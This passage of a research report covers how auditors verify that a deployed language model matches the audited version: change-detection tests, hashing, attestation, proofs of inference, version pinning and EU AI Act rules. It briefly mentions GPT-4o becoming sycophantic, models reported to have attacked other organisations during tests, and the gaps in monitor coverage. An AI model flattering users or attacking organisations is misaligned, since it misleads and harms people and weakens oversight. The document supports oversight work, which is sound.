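| Mistral-7B | Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Researchers' own machine (control) | 6.0% | 8.4% |
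| Gemma-2-9B | Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |

Both tests showed that the two Llama services differed from the reference, but they gave opposite results for Mistral on Hugging Face. The conflict arose because Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place and spoiled the position-by-position comparison. Restoring the space lowered the rate from 100% to 21.1%. In the controls, changing only the chip pushed some false-alarm rates well above 5%.

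The rank-based test needs only one request per prompt, and the prompts look like ordinary use. But the auditor needs the weights to run her own copy, so she can't use the test on GPT or Claude.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the answer. Log probabilities are much more informative than the text alone. A token whose probability falls from 60% to 55% will usually still appear in the answer, but anyone who can see the probabilities will notice the difference.

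Chauvin and colleagues found that one very short prompt is enough to detect a changed model. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates. These vary a little even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider's servers process each request together with others. So they repeat the request many times, average each candidate's log probability, and do the same at a later date. They then take the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages and use a permutation test to judge whether it is larger than chance would explain.

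To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Some alterations were drastic, while others were a single step of fine-tuning on one example. The method's overall AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. A short multiple-choice algebra quiz reached 0.878, and given the uncertainty in these figures, it may be about as accurate as the method. At the prices the researchers used for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, however, sampling once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for the quiz.

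The method reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though the researchers showed this only for fairly small models. LoRA fine-tuning, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of additional numbers, was hard for every method to detect. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. Developers' updates normally involve far more than one step, so this is probably a minor weakness for an auditor.

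Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the weights to stay fixed.

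None of the 37 apparent changes has been confirmed. The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. At least one change was probably harmless. The probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, which suggests a small correction to the software that turns tokens into text.

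The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate across providers, they would have expected about six over the same period. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not change those models in its API, at least not by enough to pass the researchers' strict threshold.

### Looking for ties

Most APIs do not return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use text alone to get nearly the same sensitivity as methods that rely on log probabilities. They do this with "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely next token.

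The method works because a low temperature magnifies small differences between tokens' internal scores. If one token's score is higher than another's by *δ*, then at temperature *T* the model picks it e<sup>*δ*/*T*</sup> times as often. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small update moves their scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's share of the two rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need roughly 300,000 answers to have a good chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000 to 1, so the other token almost never appears. If one token was already well ahead before the update, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature.

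Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and small fluctuations on the servers make them fairly common. To find them, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most services the researchers tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

In a simplified version of the test, an auditor has found five border inputs. On the day of her audit, she sends each one 50 times and sees both tokens about equally often. A week later, she sends each one three times.

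If the model hasn't changed, each answer is like the toss of a fair coin. If she raised the alarm whenever all three answers to a single prompt matched, the chance of a false alarm would be 2 × (½)³, or 25%. Using ten answers instead of three would reduce this to 2 × (½)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.2%. She could also stay with three answers per prompt and raise the alarm only if all three match on each of the five prompts, which takes 15 requests per check. The chance of a false alarm would then be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which is about one every three years if she checks once a day.

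If an update has broken all five ties, each prompt gives the same token every time, and she is certain to raise the alarm. If it has broken only four, the fifth prompt's answers are still a coin flip and match only 25% of the time, so she misses the change in three checks out of four. She would always catch this update if she required matching answers on only four of the five prompts, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 1.6%, or about six false alarms a year.

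The researchers replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a graded measure of difference, using the same five prompts and three answers to each. The check detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.9. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Running the check every hour for a year would cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the best text-only alternative had an AUC of 0.61.

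They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has public confirmation, which is rare in this field. The provider Together AI had noted in its changelog on 29 January that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters would go to a different one with 14 billion. Two other changes, to the same DeepSeek model at two companies, may have been similar replacements.

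The method doesn't work on every endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues surveyed 131 endpoints and found border inputs for up to 78% of them. On two others, the service hid the start of the model's reasoning, which the method requires. They also left out expensive endpoints, so the survey provides little evidence about the flagship models that outside evaluators usually test.

### Resellers and coding agents

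Two papers from late 2026 deal with commercial services more directly. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. The researchers used the developer's own API as a reference wherever there was one, so their test also works for closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

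One test uses five prompts that each ask the model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some options more often than others, and these preferences differ from one model to another. For each prompt, the auditor stores 1,000 answers from the reference and later collects 50 from the relay. A chi-squared test compares how often each option came up with its expected frequency, and the auditor combines the five results into one *p*-value.

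Miao and colleagues tried this on all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and found a clear difference between honest service and substitution. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were right. Auditing one of these four models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reference answers cost less than $1.

An outside evaluator could adapt this method to check whether the released model gives the same answers as the early snapshot she tested. She could store 5,000 answers to the five prompts while she has pre-release access, then send the same prompts to the public API on launch day and compare the results. This would cost about a dollar at these prices. It might not work as well as it did on relays, because Miao and colleagues compared models with different names, and two snapshots of one model are probably more alike.

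She would also have to match the settings exactly. Miao and colleagues made 26 changes to the settings without changing the model. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of its audits under moderate changes, such as being told to answer in lowercase. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the larger changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable and passed at least 69% of its audits under minor changes. The test could also miss a change, since some of the large ones had no effect on the verdicts for Claude or DeepSeek.

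*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious the problem of false accusations is for coding agents, products such as Claude Code in which a model reads, edits and runs code. The company running such a service chooses the system prompt, reasoning mode and sampling settings, and may change them for good reasons. The researchers set up an honest service with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in nine ordinary configurations and tried six existing tests on it. Every test wrongly flagged the service as running a different model in at least one configuration. With reasoning switched off, Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test both flagged it every time.

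When Lu and colleagues compared services with only the default configuration, using their own measurements, making the audits four times as long raised the false-accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. The rate rose because changing the reasoning mode changes the answers, and a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect.

A margin of tolerance doesn't solve the problem either. Three permitted configurations were further from the default than three altered models, including a 4-bit version and one with its refusals removed. A margin wide enough to accept every permitted configuration would therefore also accept the model without refusals.

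Lu and colleagues instead list the permitted configurations in advance, record how the model behaves in each, and reject a service only if it matches none of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the false-accusation rate from 68.6% to 1.4%. Their complete method, which combines several kinds of evidence, reached an average AUC of 0.992 across 18 combinations of model, software and tasks, while none of the older tests exceeded 0.77. It did worse (0.877) when someone had blended the model with a closely related one.

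Their solution suits a customer who wants to know whether she is getting the model she paid for. A safety auditor may need a narrower list, restricted to configurations she has tested for the behaviour in question. Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on can make a model less safe, so a mode that is acceptable to a customer could still invalidate an audit.

### What these tests cannot tell an auditor

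For most closed models, the auditor has no copy of the weights and no independent reference. She can compare the API's current outputs with outputs she recorded earlier, but this won't reveal a change the developer made before her first recording. Proving that the weights are identical requires other evidence, such as hashes or attestation.

Few services return log probabilities, which provide the most sensitive measurements. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them. Access can also become more restrictive. In September 2025, while they were monitoring GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for requests made through the gateway, although its own API still allowed one.

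Consumer apps are even harder to check because users normally can't set the temperature or see token probabilities. Checks through the API can easily miss a change made only in the app, such as the altered instructions behind the Grok incidents.

Small checks can miss faults that affect only some requests. Anthropic's routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, so a check of 15 independent requests would have had an 89% chance of missing it. Even at the bug's 16% peak, the same check would have included only two or three affected answers on average. A provider could also treat recognisable test queries differently from ordinary ones.

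Harmless changes, such as new chips, a missing space or a revised text decoder, can also set off an alarm, and the auditor usually can't tell from the test whether the provider changed the weights or the infrastructure. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects the output, whatever its origin. That is reasonable for research that others need to reproduce, but an auditor who investigated every such change would spend much of her time on changes unrelated to safety.

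A detected difference doesn't show whether the model's behaviour has become better or worse. The same test could have flagged both the update that made GPT-4o flattering and the one that improved GPT-5's answers to people in distress. A test might also miss some serious changes. Even when Lu and colleagues let Gao and colleagues' test use their list of permitted configurations, it did worse than chance at recognising the version of Qwen3.5-27B without refusals. The test has models continue Wikipedia articles, a task that gives no grounds for refusal.

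Chauvin and colleagues recommend their method as a cheap first check that can prompt a fuller investigation. If it signals a change, the auditor would repeat her original behavioral tests on the new version, and ideally on the old one at the same time and with the same settings. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, she can compare the new results only with the answers she saved.

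## Fixing and proving which version was audited

An auditor would need statistical tests less if the provider could prove that it was still serving the model she had tested. Providers already go part of the way with version pinning, which promises that an identifier will always refer to the same version. But these promises mostly cover the weights, and customers have to trust that providers keep them. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators who assess a model once also tend to assume that the API will keep serving it.

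### What providers promise

Anthropic makes the most definite promise, but it covers only the model behind a fixed name, not the infrastructure around it. Anthropic releases any updated version under a new name, and tells customers who notice different behaviour under an old name that an infrastructure change is the most likely cause. *The next generation of Claude Models* also described models with the same snapshot date as identical on every platform. Even with identical weights, service differed between platforms in August 2025, when Anthropic's routing bug affected a far smaller share of requests on Amazon's platform than on Anthropic's own.

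OpenAI's wording is broader and less precise. *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let customers lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent", but it doesn't specify which components stay fixed. It lists a single undated name, `gpt-6-astra`, under a heading that covers both snapshots and aliases, so customers can't tell whether OpenAI might later point that name to newer weights. OpenAI's *API Overview* advises customers to pin a version and run their own evaluations.

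Willison (2025) quotes a firmer statement by Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that the company never silently changed models in its API, with the explicit exception of `chatgpt-4o-latest`. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring is consistent with this, as it found no changes on OpenAI's endpoints. But OpenAI does announce some changes to a model without renaming it. On 25 September 2026, it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept both names, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

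The models in ChatGPT are harder to fix to one version. OpenAI's API offers them through an alias, `chat-latest`, which the company switched to a new snapshot in June, August and October 2026. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for dated snapshots of GPT-5's chat model so that others could reproduce published research. The user would accept a secret system prompt if it stayed fixed.

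Google promises the least of the three, saying only that its stable models "usually don't change". But it gives two weeks' notice by email before pointing a "latest" alias to a different version, which would give an auditor time to record answers from the old one.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. The most sensitive outside tests need either log probabilities or control over the temperature, and Astra gives customers neither. An auditor of Astra therefore depends more on the developer's records.

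### What the audit record should contain

An audit record has to identify the whole served configuration, because almost every part of it has been known to change a model's answers.

| Component | What to record | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the files, and their numerical precision | OpenAI tested one snapshot of o1 for severe risks and shipped another |
| System prompt | A hash, with the full text in safe keeping | An unauthorised edit changed Grok's answers for several hours |
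| Filters and monitors | The version of each, and which requests it covers | OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra covers only supported requests to one of its interfaces, the Responses API |
| Routing | The rules, and every model that may answer | OpenAI redirected ChatGPT conversations about acute distress to a different model |
| Inference settings | Temperature, thinking time and service tier | Turning on reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers from Qwen3 models |
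| Serving software and hardware | The software build and type of chip | Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 although its weights had not changed |
| Dates | When testing and service began and ended | ChatGPT users received three configurations of GPT-4o within a week |
| Behaviour specification | The edition, and the clauses tested | The Model Spec gained a section on emotional reliance in October 2025 |

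The developer should hash each component separately. If it used one hash for everything, fixing a typo in the system prompt would look the same as replacing the weights.

### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, and the same file always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the hash at launch matches the hash from the audit, the auditor can be practically certain that the weights are identical. She doesn't need to see the weights to compare hashes, and the developer can publish the hash without giving away the model.

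Hashing hides short items less well because an outsider could, for example, hash every plausible temperature setting until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number before hashing and giving that number only to the auditor.

A hash contains no information about behaviour. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that a customer who checks the hash of any secret program learns only that something with that hash is running. Comparing two models' hashes also doesn't show how similar the models are. The hashes of a snapshot with one more step of training, a 4-bit copy and an unrelated model would all look equally different from the original's hash. Even saving the same weights in a new file format changes the hash.

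If every component in the record matches, the auditor can set her margin *d* to zero. If the weights don't match, she knows only that she needs other evidence, such as a new test.

An evaluator who works through an API can't hash the model's weights herself. The developer can send her a hash, but she can't tell whether it belongs to the model that answered her prompts. If the developer signs a statement giving the hash, the signature proves only who made the statement. The signed statement still has some value, because a developer that signs one hash at the audit and a different one at launch has admitted to a change, and a developer that lies leaves evidence that a court or a whistleblower could use.

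### Matching the audit to the served model

Attestation provides evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. It uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't normally read or alter. The hardware hashes the software that starts inside the environment and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key.

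Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. A secure environment starts up with publicly available software, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement of which software it is running. The developer and the auditor both check the statement.
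2. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them. The auditor does the same with her questions and test code.
3. The environment hashes everything it has received, runs the tests, and signs a certificate that ties the hashes to the overall result. The certificate goes into a public log.
4. When the developer wants to serve the model, another secure environment fetches the certificate, hashes the weights the developer loads, and stops if they don't match.
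5. A user sends an encrypted prompt. The environment returns the answer with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

In the invented example, the company could not have served snapshot B with snapshot A's certificate, because step 4 would have failed. It could still have served B from ordinary servers with no certificate, so the system only helps if somebody checks. Few users would check, but their app or an outside monitor could do it for them.

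The same approach can cover more of the served configuration. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the secure environment hashes the weights once at start-up. With each answer, it then signs a statement covering the model, the input and the system prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a commercial Microsoft Azure service that publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its system prompt and the software that runs it. If Grok had run on such a service, anyone checking the signed statements could have detected the unauthorised edit from the first affected answer.

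Filters and routers are ordinary programs, and a developer may want to keep their source code secret. Imamura proposes using two secure environments. The first builds the program and certifies which source code it came from, and the second audits the source code and certifies the results. The running program came from the audited code if both certificates contain the same source hash and the program's own hash matches the one in the build certificate. Imamura's prototype performed only the audit step, running a standard security checker on Python code.

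Genuine certificates can still mislead, because a developer may run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Snapshot A breaks the rule in about 0.2% of conversations, so an audit of 1,000 conversations would find no violations about 14% of the time. A company that repeated the audit ten times with fresh conversations would have a 77% chance of getting at least one certificate that reports no violations. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on a certificate should specify the audit in advance. Requiring developers to register each run before it starts would also help.

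### Costs and limits of the prototypes

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype in Amazon's secure environments on ordinary processors, without the GPUs that normally run language models. They used a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by commercial standards.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
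| No secure environment, same number of processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 |

The researchers report that the secure environment cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. By their own prices, however, the 21.7 figure compares the *unprotected* processor with the GPU, and the secure environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. An audit of 1,000 conversations with 500 tokens of output each would cost $29 and take about three days, which is acceptable for an audit but too slow for a popular chatbot.

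Most of the overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a suitable GPU could reduce it to about five times, and Nvidia now sells several GPUs with a secure mode. When they wrote, the secure mode did not work across multiple GPUs, which the largest models require.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit a 4-bit compressed copy of a model and serve the full model, with a certificate proving that the copy was made from it. They call the audit of the copy a valid approximation. But the certificate proves only where the copy came from, and in Kaya's experiments 4-bit compression changed how often one model complied with jailbreaks. An auditor who accepted the approximation would still be testing a different version from the one users receive.

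Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack secure environments, and Imamura's security analysis excludes physical attacks. That is a serious gap if the developer owns the building where the machines are kept. Running the audit on hardware from several vendors would make the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then leak the weights.

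### Mathematical proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference does not require trusting a hardware vendor. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash, and then supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced a given answer. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

These proofs are slow to produce. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) gives times of just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, using a system called zkLLM, and about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. Even if one 15-minute proof could cover a whole answer, proving 1,000 answers one after another would take about ten days. Schnabl and colleagues describe such methods as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. *Hollow-LLM Attack* also shows that a provider can commit to weights made up largely of padding, do only the work of a much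 smaller model, and still produce valid proofs. This is less of a risk if the auditor tested the committed weights herself, because she would have tested the padded model.

In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider proves only a random sample of requests, which takes less computation than proving them all. The provider first commits to a reference model. For each answer, it records the scores behind every choice of token and gives the user a commitment to that record, so it can't rewrite the record later. The records take up about 1 kilobyte per token, and the provider can delete them if nobody asks for an audit within a set period. If a provider used a different model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests.

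For now, secure hardware seems more practical than proofs for large models. Proofs may be suitable for checking a small sample of answers in disputes where neither side trusts the hardware.

### Keeping the audited snapshot

If the hashes don't match, the auditor will want to test the old and new versions side by side. She may also want to run a test that did not exist at the time of the audit, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it ran its new mental-health tests on the August version of GPT-5.

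Outsiders can do the same only while the old version remains available. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-4.5, a preview model, was due to leave the API in July 2025, less than five months after release. OpenAI scheduled the original o3 and GPT-5 snapshots for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

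Google permanently deactivates retired models, and outsiders can lose access before then. In September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so a newly appointed auditor could not have tested models that other customers were still using.

These schedules cover models on sale, so they omit the early snapshots that METR and Apollo tested, which never went on sale. Even a dated name may not identify the tested version. For example, the o1 snapshot in OpenAI's retirement list is `o1-2024-12-17`, which has the date of the improved version that the o1 system card did not cover.

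A developer can withdraw a model from sale and still keep its weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Auditors would need a similar promise for the pre-release snapshots they test, and a right to have new tests run on those snapshots.

The main objection to giving copies to evaluators or an independent archive is that each copy gives thieves another target, and a developer can't recall stolen weights. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals with a little fine-tuning. It is probably safer for the developer to keep the snapshot and the auditor to keep its hash. When the auditor wants a new test, the developer loads the snapshot into a secure environment, which confirms that the hash matches. This arrangement fails if the developer deletes the snapshot, so the audit contract should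 specify how long the developer must keep it and what happens if it is lost.

Storing a copy of a model is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Keeping chips ready to serve an old model to the public costs far more, and Google gave limited capacity as its reason for restricting Gemini 2.5. But an archived snapshot needs chips only while somebody is testing it. The developer would also have to archive the serving software, because the same weights can give different answers when run on different software.

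### The case against strict pinning

Under strict pinning, a developer could not change a model until an auditor had tested the new version, which would sometimes leave a known fault in place. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, a pinning rule might have let OpenAI return to a version that had already passed an audit, but the emergency change to the system prompt would have had to wait. In October 2025 there was no better version to return to, and waiting for an audit would have delayed the patch for conversations with people in distress.

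Large services also run many configurations at once. GPT-6 Astra has five levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI sells it in Standard, Batch, Flex, Fast and Ultrafast tiers. If every level works in every tier, there are 25 combinations, not counting system prompts, filters, regions or A/B tests. An auditor could not test them all before every change, and a developer could hardly maintain the service if it had to freeze them all.

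These are good reasons not to freeze the product, but they don't apply to pinning the audit record. A developer can still make an urgent change if it logs the new hashes and the time. The audit result then stays attached to the configuration the auditor tested, and anyone relying on the result can see when that configuration was replaced. OpenAI's notice about the image fault already lists the models, the date and the kind of task affected. The company could have added hashes from before and after the fix, and kept the faulty version so that an auditor could measure the difference.

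A busy service would produce a very long log, but separate hashes let the auditor look only for changes to the components her finding depends on. If she had tested GPT-6 Sol for flattery in written conversations, she could probably have ignored the repair to its image encoding, but she would have wanted to know about a new system prompt the day it was introduced.

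## What laws, codes and company policies require when a model changes

Laws in Europe and three American states, as well as the largest developers' own policies, address when a developer must retest a changed model or notify someone of the change. Nearly all of these rules concern catastrophic or very widespread harm. They mostly let the developer judge whether a change is significant enough to require either step, and none of the laws ties an audit to a named version.

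### What counts as a changed model in the EU

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for models that change after release. Its strictest duties for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office.

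The Act states the duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, gives the details. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that hasn't signed has to show its compliance another way.

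The Commission does not consider a model new when the company that made it trains it further. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that all later development by the original provider, whether before or after release, belongs to the same model's lifecycle. By that reasoning, GPT-4o and all its updates were one model. This helps an auditor because OpenAI could not have escaped its duties by calling an update minor, but it also means that the legal term "model" doesn't identify a particular version.

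The Commission applies a different rule to companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. Computing power is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Qi and colleagues changed how GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

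The Code comes closer to dealing with versions. For most purposes of risk assessment, Samwald and colleagues define "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, although the word means a single version when the Code compares two models. The versions that create the risk include the most advanced ones, the same ones with few or no safeguards, and any that are widely used. A company that tested only one early snapshot would therefore have trouble showing that it had assessed the whole model, but the Code does not require a separate test of each version.

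### When a company must update its Model Report

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it has to prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the versions on offer and how their safeguards and risks differ, and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. The company also has to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions work as triggers for re-testing, although the company writes them itself.

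The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. Reasons can include one of the listed conditions occurring, a better test that casts doubt on the earlier results, and a serious incident or near miss. Another is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, which Samwald and colleagues say could result from further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer. A company could therefore trigger the duty without changing the weights, by having the model use much more computing power on each answer.

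The deadline for the update depends on whether the change was deliberate. If it was, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse any parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate. For anything else, such as a bug or a newly discovered weakness, it has a "reasonable amount of time". Once the company has approved the update internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access.

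If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The interim report must include the company's reasons for accepting the risk, but can leave out the full test results. Users could then have the changed model for about three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

A company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, one six-monthly report could easily have covered two or three of them.

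These rules avoid the main objection to strict pinning, which is that it delays urgent repairs. OpenAI could probably have released its October 2025 patch for conversations with people in distress without updating a report first, because the patch, though deliberate, gave it no obvious reason to think the model's risks had become less acceptable. Nobody introduced Anthropic's routing bugs of August 2025 on purpose, so the slower deadline would have applied to them if they were serious enough to count.

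A company's obligations are less clear when an update makes a model slightly worse. The late October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna was less accurate, and the Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the possible sources of systemic risk. OpenAI could reasonably reply that somewhat more factual errors do not make a risk to society unacceptable. The Code gives no figure for a "material" change, so the AI Office would have to dispute OpenAI's judgement rather than show that the change exceeded a set limit.

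The Code requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. This is the closest equivalent in these rules to *d*, the margin an auditor needs in order to apply a result from one snapshot to another. The company chooses the size of the margin and must describe and justify it in the report.

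An updated report must contain a log of changes with a date and a version number, which identifies the version of the report, not the model. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary. The Code doesn't require the company to tell outside evaluators that the snapshot they tested is out of date.

### Outside evaluators and "similarly safe" models

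Signatories to the Code have to let qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators should get enough time, information and computing power, and access to a version with few safeguards where appropriate. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had less time than that with GPT-4.5 and o3, before the Code existed, but its four weeks with GPT-5 would roughly meet the standard.

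The Code does not require developers to give evaluators the final version before launch. A developer could still give them an early snapshot, train the model for another month and argue that nothing material had changed, as OpenAI did with o1. But the developer would have to describe in its Model Report how test scores compare across versions. Such a description could have settled which o1 results applied to the released model, although it would have gone to the AI Office and not necessarily to the public.

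Evaluators get better access to the shipped version after launch. The company must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version on the market, including any written reasoning, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. An organisation that tested an early snapshot could use this access to repeat its tests on the released model, if the company selects it. The company sets the selection criteria and must publish them.

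A company may skip outside evaluation before launch if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The other exemption matters more for updates. A company can rely on earlier work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must be one the company knows well and has no other reason to consider unsafe. It must also have been through the full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025. For each risk, the company then has to establish three things about the new model:

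1. It does not create any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. It has no known difference, for instance in its design, tendencies or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

This exemption makes sense for a smaller, weaker model from the same family, because outside experts would learn little from repeating a bioweapons test on a model that is worse at biology than one they have already tested. It is less convincing for late training that changes how a model behaves, since Kaya's experiments suggest that a light set of capability benchmarks could miss such a change. The third condition covers only *known* differences in tendencies, and a company that has never tested for a behaviour won't know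 of any difference in it. The Code is meant to compensate for this by calling for a wide safety margin where the company lacks information.

If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. The new model can stay on the market in the meantime, as long as the company still has grounds to consider the risks acceptable.

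### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

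The European Commission can now evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The European Commission began using its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act by sending two sets of formal requests for information, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned training data and copyright. The other concerned safety, including independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for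 information* gives 24 August, which seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday. If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can then test a model itself.

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, warned on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, so an auditor could not learn from it whether Europeans were using the version she had tested.

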